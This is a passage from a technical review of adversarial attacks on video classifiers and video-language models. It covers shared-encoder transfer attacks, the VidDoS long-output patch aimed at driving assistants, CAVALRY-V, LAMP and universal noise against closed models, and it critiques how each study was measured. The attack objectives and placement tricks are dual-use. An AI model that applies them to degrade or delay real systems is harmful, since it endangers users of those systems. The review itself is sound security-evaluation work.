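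Attacks transfer better when they target the surrogate's intermediate features. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard attack on the surrogate TPN-101 fooled models of other designs 52.5 percent of the time. A further round of optimisation on TPN-101's intermediate features raised the rate to 81.1 percent. This supports the shared-feature account, which Xie and colleagues also gave as their reason for disturbing intermediate features in U3D. However, Wang and colleagues made a new perturbation for each video, so a universal one might gain less.

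### Shared pretraining

Many developers now build on a video foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of data and released publicly. *From Pretrain to Pain*, from November 2025, tests an attack by someone who has the public model but knows nothing about the victim's task or training data. The attack uses no labels and changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the foundation model produces for each frame and passes to the rest of the system.

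The attack maximises the sum of three terms. The first is the distance between the original and perturbed embeddings. The second increases as a perturbed frame's embedding becomes less similar to that of its own original, relative to the embeddings of other frames. The third increases as neighbouring perturbed frames become less similar to each other, as in Kim and colleagues' method.

The main test used VideoMAE as the surrogate, with ε = 8. The victims were four systems that find when actions occur in long videos. Three keep VideoMAE's weights frozen and train only the parts that follow it, while AdaTAD also fine-tunes VideoMAE. The scores are mean average precision on the THUMOS14 dataset, where 100 is perfect detection. The middle column uses only the distance between embeddings.

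| Victim | VideoMAE weights | No attack | Distance only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.4 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Tridet | Frozen | 49.9 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.2 | 19.2 | 4.1 |

The attacker's access to the shared encoder causes most of the damage, since even the distance-only attack removes well over half of each system's performance. In systems that keep the encoder frozen, the attacker has its exact weights, so only the later parts are unseen. AdaTAD holds up better because fine-tuning changes those weights, but the full attack still reduces its score by more than 90 percent.

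These perturbations are made separately for each video. The study therefore shows that shared pretraining strongly helps such perturbations transfer, but not that it would do the same for one fixed perturbation. The objective needs no labels, so an attacker could average it over public videos, but the resulting universal perturbation might lose as much effect as I2V did when Kim and colleagues made it universal.

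Two models with the same architecture and training photographs can differ in how vulnerable they are. Çağatan and colleagues compared successive versions of MoCo, a method for training image models without labels. Universal perturbations reduced the first version's accuracy by 77 percent and the second's by 39 percent. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to an extra network component used in training. They also cite earlier work in which non-robust features were less useful to models trained without labels, which suggests that such features may not carry over between training methods.

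### How much of a success rate is transfer?

Kim and colleagues may count videos that the victim model already gets wrong as successful attacks, in which case their success rate on Kinetics would be 28.6 percent even without an attack.

Let E be the victim's error rate on clean video and S the reported success rate. If the videos it already misclassifies stay misclassified, the share of correct answers lost is

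(S − E) / (1 − E).

For the unshifted SlowFast-101 perturbation, the average success rate of 61.3 percent becomes (61.3 − 28.6) / 71.4, or about 46 percent. The adjustment matters most for victims with a different architecture:

| Victim on Kinetics | Clean error | Reported success | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-101 | 30.2% | 98.6% | 98% |
| SlowFast-50 | 29.0% | 76.1% | 66% |
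| TPN-50 | 26.1% | 49.8% | 32% |
| TPN-101 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 28% |
| NonLocal-50 | 30.5% | 48.4% | 26% |
| NonLocal-101 | 30.5% | 48.8% | 26% |

If Kim and colleagues counted videos the models already misclassified, a perturbation that seems to fool unfamiliar designs half the time makes them lose between a quarter and a third of their correct answers. The loss would be somewhat larger if the noise also corrected some existing mistakes. If Kim and colleagues excluded those videos, the reported figures stand.

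Other studies use different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Study | What counts towards the rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Apparently all test videos | Clean errors may raise the rate |
| Wei and colleagues | One clip per class that all six models classify correctly | No floor, but the clips may be unusually easy |
| Wang and colleagues | One video per class that all victims classify correctly | Same |
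| *From Pretrain to Pain*, question answering | Questions the victim answered correctly before the attack | No floor |
| Park and colleagues | Images on which the attack already fools the surrogate | Failures on the surrogate do not count |
| Xie and colleagues, transfer between five classifiers | Videos on which the attack already fools the surrogate | Same |

Removing clean errors does not show how much any noise of the same strength would achieve. Kim and colleagues' comparison tables include no random-noise baseline at ε = 16. Uniform noise alone would be too weak a baseline, because even unoptimised procedural noise did far better in Xie and colleagues' tests. *From Pretrain to Pain* includes an accidental control, a rival attack with the same budget that lowered AdaTAD's score only from 53.2 to 52.5. The damage from the full attack therefore depends on the pattern of the noise, not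 only on its strength.

### A fair transfer test

"Unseen" can mean that a victim has new weights, a new architecture or new training data. Kim and colleagues' six victims differ in design, but all are built on 50- or 101-layer residual networks, and so is their best image surrogate. Good transfer among them does not guarantee transfer to a video transformer. A fair test would have these features:

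- **One change at a time.** Starting from the surrogate, the test would retrain the same architecture from new random weights, then change only the architecture, and then only the training data. It would also state whether the models share pretrained weights.
- **Separate results for each victim.** An average that includes the surrogate's own architecture makes transfer look better. SlowFast-101 without time shifts averages 61.3 percent over all six Kinetics victims but 48.2 percent over the four with other designs.
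- **A common set of videos.** Every attack should face the same videos, and the main result should be the share of each victim's correct answers lost. Videos on which the attack fails against the surrogate should stay in the count.
- **Noise controls at the same ε.** These should include uniform noise and structured noise with random parameters, with the same number of frames and the same repetition as the attack.
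- **Victims kept out of the tuning.** Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues chose settings by comparing success rates on the victim models, and Kim and colleagues appear to have done the same. The attacker then benefits from information about supposedly unseen models. The final test should use victims that played no part in those choices.
- **Enough videos and repeated runs.** With one video for each of UCF-101's 101 classes, a success rate near 50 percent could be off by about 10 points in either direction. A universal perturbation also needs several runs from different starting points and training samples, because testing one perturbation on more videos cannot show whether that perturbation was unusually lucky.

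## Do universal perturbations work against video-language models and other newer systems?

Universal perturbations can make video-language models give wrong or extremely long answers, but the evidence is narrower than for classifiers. Nearly all the strong results come from small open models. The universal perturbations in these tests are also static, usually one image or patch repeated on every frame. None of the studies below tests a video-language model against a universal perturbation that repeats a sequence of different noise frames, such as U3D or BTC-UAP.

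### What frame sampling does to a temporal pattern

After a video-language model samples frames from a video, an image encoder turns each frame into a list of features. Another component compresses these features into tokens, the units of input that the language model processes along with the question.

Suppose the model takes every 30th frame, which is one per second at 30 frames a second. If the noise repeats every 10 frames, then video frames 1, 31, 61 and so on all carry noise frame 1, and the other nine noise frames never reach the model. If the noise repeats every 16 frames, the model receives noise frames 1, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 before the cycle starts again. The formula for GOPs also applies, with the gap between sampled frames in place of the GOP length, and gives 16 / gcd(16, 30) = 8 different noise frames.

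Those eight noise frames are also in reverse order and skip every second frame, so the model receives only odd-numbered ones. Noise that changes gradually would still change fairly gradually, but noise that alternates between two patterns would lose one of them entirely.

Many models read a fixed number of frames, so the gap between those frames depends on the length of the video. A model that takes eight evenly spaced frames from a video of 1,792 frames has a gap of 224, a multiple of 16, and receives the same noise frame every time. If the video is a quarter of a second longer, at 1,800 frames, the gap is 225 and the model receives eight consecutive noise frames in their original order. *CAVALRY-V* points out that other models pick frames at scene changes or by a learned measure of importance. An attacker cannot predict those choices without knowing the model. Repeating one noise image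 on every frame avoids the problem.

Leaving some frames clean weakens an attack considerably. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Video-LLaMA, an open model that reads up to eight frames. They had full access to the model and tailored the noise to each video. Their success rate counts only questions the model answered correctly before the attack.

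| Share of video frames with noise | Noisy frames among the eight sampled, on average | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

Increasing the number of noisy sampled frames from about six to eight raises the success rate by 23 points, more than increasing it from one to six does.

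Many models also pool the frames by averaging their features. If noise shifts the features of all eight frames by 8 units in the same direction, the average shifts by 8. If only one frame carries noise, the average shifts by 1. If all eight carry noise but their features shift in unrelated directions, the average shifts by about 8/√8, or 2.8. Noise therefore has more effect after pooling if it shifts every frame's features in a similar way, much as with the frame averaging that TC-UAP was designed to withstand.

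### VidDoS: a patch that makes answers very long

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIDDoS* that sampling and pooling remove noise spread thinly over whole frames. Their attack instead replaces a small square in the bottom right corner of every frame with a fixed patch, so sampling cannot miss it. The attack is universal because it uses the same patch on every video. However, the patch is not faint, because its pixels can take any valid value.

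The patch makes the model write far more text than the question requires, which wastes computation and delays the answer. The attacker needs full access to the victim model to compute the patch. The objective rewards long, repetitive text and penalises answers that start with "yes" or "no" or that end early.

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on two driving video datasets, BDDX and D²-City, and a general video dataset, VideoSimpleQA. They limited answers to 512 tokens. The table shows the average answer length in tokens before and after the attack.

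| Victim model | BDDX | D²-City | VideoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28 → 334 | 3 → 164 | 89 → 352 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 → 395 | 2 → 255 | 29 → 170 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2 → 411 | 2 → 234 | 31 → 463 |

The paper's headline figure, a 205-fold increase in answer length, comes from Video-LLaVA on BDDX, where a normal answer is two tokens long. The paper also claims that answers take more than 15 times as long, but the 15 seems to be a number of seconds, not a multiple. Qwen3-VL's answer time on BDDX rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, a factor of about 97.

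Tang and colleagues also compared the patch with faint added noise on Qwen3-VL. The model produced 172.6 tokens on average with the patch and 2.0 with the noise, the same as with no attack. They conclude that the model resists subtle pixel changes. However, they don't give the noise's limit, and they label it "patch delta", so it may have covered only the corner. If so, the test shows that large changes beat small ones in the same place, not that a patch beats noise on the full frame.

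Larger patches produced longer outputs, from 94.5 tokens with a 48 by 48 pixel patch to 307.8 with a 224 by 224 pixel patch. Having the model read 8 frames instead of 16 more than doubled the length, from 172.6 to 371.4 tokens, so sparse sampling gives no protection when every frame carries the patch. The exact lengths are unreliable, though. For what appears to be the same model, dataset and default patch, the paper reports averages of 172.6, 394.6 and 487.3 tokens in three tests, without explaining the difference.

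The patch is also not fully universal, since it apparently had no effect outside driving scenes. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a patch computed on driving footage from BDDX produced 487 tokens on D²-City, another driving dataset, but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA, fewer than the 89 that the model averaged on clean videos in the main test. Tang and colleagues report no results for a patch used on a different model from the one it was computed on.

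They also simulated a driving assistant that answers questions about a live stream and can't start one answer until it has finished the last. The delay builds up as

Dₜ = aₜ + max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − Δ),

where aₜ is the time the current answer takes and Δ is the time between questions. If each answer takes 10 seconds and a question arrives every second, the delays are 10, 19 and 28 seconds. Tang and colleagues call this dangerous because a driver needs about 2.7 seconds to take back control. But a yes-or-no answer needs only about two tokens, so an operator could prevent most of the delay by capping answers at ten tokens instead of 512. The assistant might still fail to give a usable answer.

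### Faint noise on every frame

A comparison in *CAVALRY-V* is the best test of whether faint universal noise affects video-language models. The paper's own attack generates new noise for each video, so it is not strictly universal. The paper compares this attack with X-Transfer, a universal noise image that other researchers had released for models that link images and text. It applies the same X-Transfer image to every frame.

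The generator was trained with InternVL-2.5-1B as the surrogate and a noise limit of 16/255. The attacker had no access to the victim models. The table shows a language model's scores for answers to questions about videos between 30 seconds and 6 minutes long. A lower score means a more successful attack.

| Victim model | No attack | X-Transfer (universal) | CAVALRY-V (per video) |
|---|---|---|---|
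| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| QwenVL-2.5-7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

On average, CAVALRY-V lowers the score by 10 percent and X-Transfer lowers it by 8 percent. X-Transfer uses a single universal image, which the attacker only has to add to each frame. The comparison doesn't show how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses one perturbation for every video, because the two attacks also differ in their objectives, surrogates and training data.

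The "average improvement" of 22.8 percent in the abstract is how much larger CAVALRY-V's effect is than the next-best attack's, not the size of the effect itself. On GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, CAVALRY-V causes a drop of 0.18 and the next-best attack causes a drop of 0.17, which counts as an improvement of 5.9 percent.

CAVALRY-V lowered the scores of the two commercial models, Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, by 10 and 13 percent and those of the open models by 6 to 14 percent, although the paper describes the commercial models as more robust. Some of the commercial models' drop may not be specific to CAVALRY-V. GCMA, an older attack built for video classifiers, lowered the open models' scores by 0.01 to 0.02 but lowered Gemini's by 0.11 and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 0.08. The table has no random-noise baseline, so it doesn't show how much any noise of this strength would lower the scores.

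The tests on commercial models also look small. In one question category, both models' scores change only in steps of 0.25, as they would with four questions. The 0.01 difference between the two attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini therefore means little.

One example in the paper suggests that the attack can fail when a model doesn't need the picture to answer, a limit that doesn't apply to attacks on classifiers. After the attack, a model misidentified a Mercedes-Benz as a Fiat but still correctly described non-Newtonian fluids, which it could do from what it had learned in training.

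### LAMP: two noisy images among clean ones

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls only some of the images a model receives, such as the advertisements on a web page. The attack targets multi-image models, which accept several images in one question. These models can also take a video as a series of images, and one of the paper's five benchmarks, MVBench, is a video benchmark.

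LAMP consists of two fixed noise images, with a limit of 12/255, which the attacker adds to two of the pictures. Ishmam and colleagues computed them on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 training examples. One part of the objective lowers the probability of the correct answer and changes the model's internal features. Another part, which they call "contagious", changes attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. It makes tokens from clean pictures draw more on tokens from noisy ones, so two noisy pictures can affect how the model processes the rest. The last part weakens the link between a picture and its number in the question, so the attack depends less on the order of the pictures.

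In one test, the contagious part raised the success rate from 61.1 to 73.4 percent, but in a table for the same model and benchmark, removing it lowered the rate by only 3 points. Using two noise images instead of one helped substantially, but more than two added little.

LAMP's success rate over seven models and five benchmarks averaged 75.8 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for the strongest rival attack in each case. On MVBench alone, the figures were 80.0 and 63.1 percent. Ishmam and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success and don't give the models' error rates on clean inputs. That matters because a model that guesses on four-option questions is wrong 75 percent of the time even without an attack.

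Results for the weaker attacks limit this uncertainty. On MVBench, the least effective attack on Mantis-CLIP had a success rate of 54.4 percent. Unless that attack corrected more answers than it spoiled, the model's error rate on clean videos was at most 54.4 percent. If so, LAMP's success rate of 77.7 percent means that the model lost at least 51 percent of its correct answers. For the unseen model that the paper lists as Qwen-2.5, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 72 percent.

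This would be a very strong effect for faint noise on two frames, and it would reverse the usual pattern, in which a perturbation works best on its own surrogate. The table of rival attacks also shows signs of copying errors. One rival has identical success rates, to two decimal places, on two models for all five benchmarks. Ishmam and colleagues do not explain how they chose which frames to perturb. If an attacker adds noise to only two frames of an ordinary video, the model will probably sample neither, so the MVBench result seems to assume that the noise is on frames the model samples.

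### How much more does tailored noise achieve?

Huang and colleagues developed I2V-MLLM, a stronger attack for single videos, which gives a sense of what faint noise can do when it doesn't have to be universal. The attack uses BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about still images, as the surrogate and limits the noise to 16 out of 255. It optimises noise for 30 percent of the frames and copies each noise frame to the neighbouring frames, so that every frame is altered.

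| Victim model | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 26.1% | 63.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 17.1% | 74.9% |

The average accuracy on this dataset, MSVD-QA, fell from 56.0 to 26.8 percent. Removing the copying step lowered the average success rate from 58.0 to 32.7 percent, which confirms that coverage matters on unseen models too. Copying the noise unchanged worked better than moving it along with the objects in the video or blending it between frames. The success rate was 40.7 percent at half the noise limit.

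Accuracy is more informative than the success rate, which counts only correct answers that become wrong. A weaker attack in the same study had an 18.8 percent success rate on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, yet the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 49.0 to 49.4 percent, because the noise also corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

An image-language model was a much better surrogate than a video-language model. Noise computed on Video-LLaMA fooled that model 64.1 percent of the time but the other three only 12 to 25 percent. Shared components probably help the attack transfer, as with classifiers. Huang and colleagues tracked how each model's features changed during the attack. The changes in VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two models the attack fooled most often, correlated perfectly with those in BLIP-2.

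I2V-MLLM also assumes that the attacker knows which questions a user will ask. Its main version also uses the correct answers, though these add only about one percentage point. A universal perturbation has to work on every video without using the questions or answers. No experiment here compares per-video and universal versions of the same attack on video-language models, so the effect of universality on the success rate is unknown. Against classifiers, the universal version of the image-based attack I2V succeeded about half as often as the per-video version.

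### Closed models and still images

The most ambitious universal attack on commercial models uses still images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to make a model describe any picture as if it showed a target chosen by the attacker, such as a cat. Each target needs its own noise image, but the same noise image is used for every picture. Making a model describe a chosen target is harder than causing just any wrong answer.

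Lu and colleagues compute the noise on several open image encoders by making the features of the perturbed pictures resemble those of the target. Earlier attacks compared a random crop of the picture with a random crop of the target at each step. In the universal case, the picture also varies, so the gradient changes erratically from step to step. Lu and colleagues average over m crops of the target, which reduces the gradient variance due to crop choice by a factor of m. They also give more weight to the parts of a picture that can plausibly be made to resemble the target, and start from noise already trained on many other targets, which let 50 steps match or beat 300 steps from scratch.

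On pictures not used to compute the noise, the attack's success rate was higher than the best earlier universal attack's by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. The new attack must therefore succeed on at least those percentages of pictures, since the earlier attack's rate can't be below zero. That is good evidence that one fixed noise image can steer a closed model. An attacker could repeat such an image on every frame of a video, as the X-Transfer test did, but Lu and colleagues study only still images.

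### How old are the tested models?

None of these papers tests a model that is at the frontier as of October 2026. The commercial models in the video tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, date from early 2025 and are smaller, cheaper versions within their families. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Lu and colleagues also name Claude 4.5, from 2025, as one commercial model that is not immune to adversarial attacks.

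The newest open model in the VidDoS tests, Qwen3-VL-4B, came out in 2025, but it is one of the smallest in its series. The four models attacked in I2V-MLLM date from 2023 and 2024, and all use the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Because of limited computing power, the CAVALRY-V tests used 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of some open models, although versions with up to 72 billion parameters rank higher on the benchmark.

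Newer models may be harder or easier to fool. A stronger language model could detect that the picture conflicts with the question, but it may still depend on an image encoder that responds to the same noise. Universal noise that changes over time could be more effective on models that sample more frames than those tested so far, because they would receive more of the temporal pattern.
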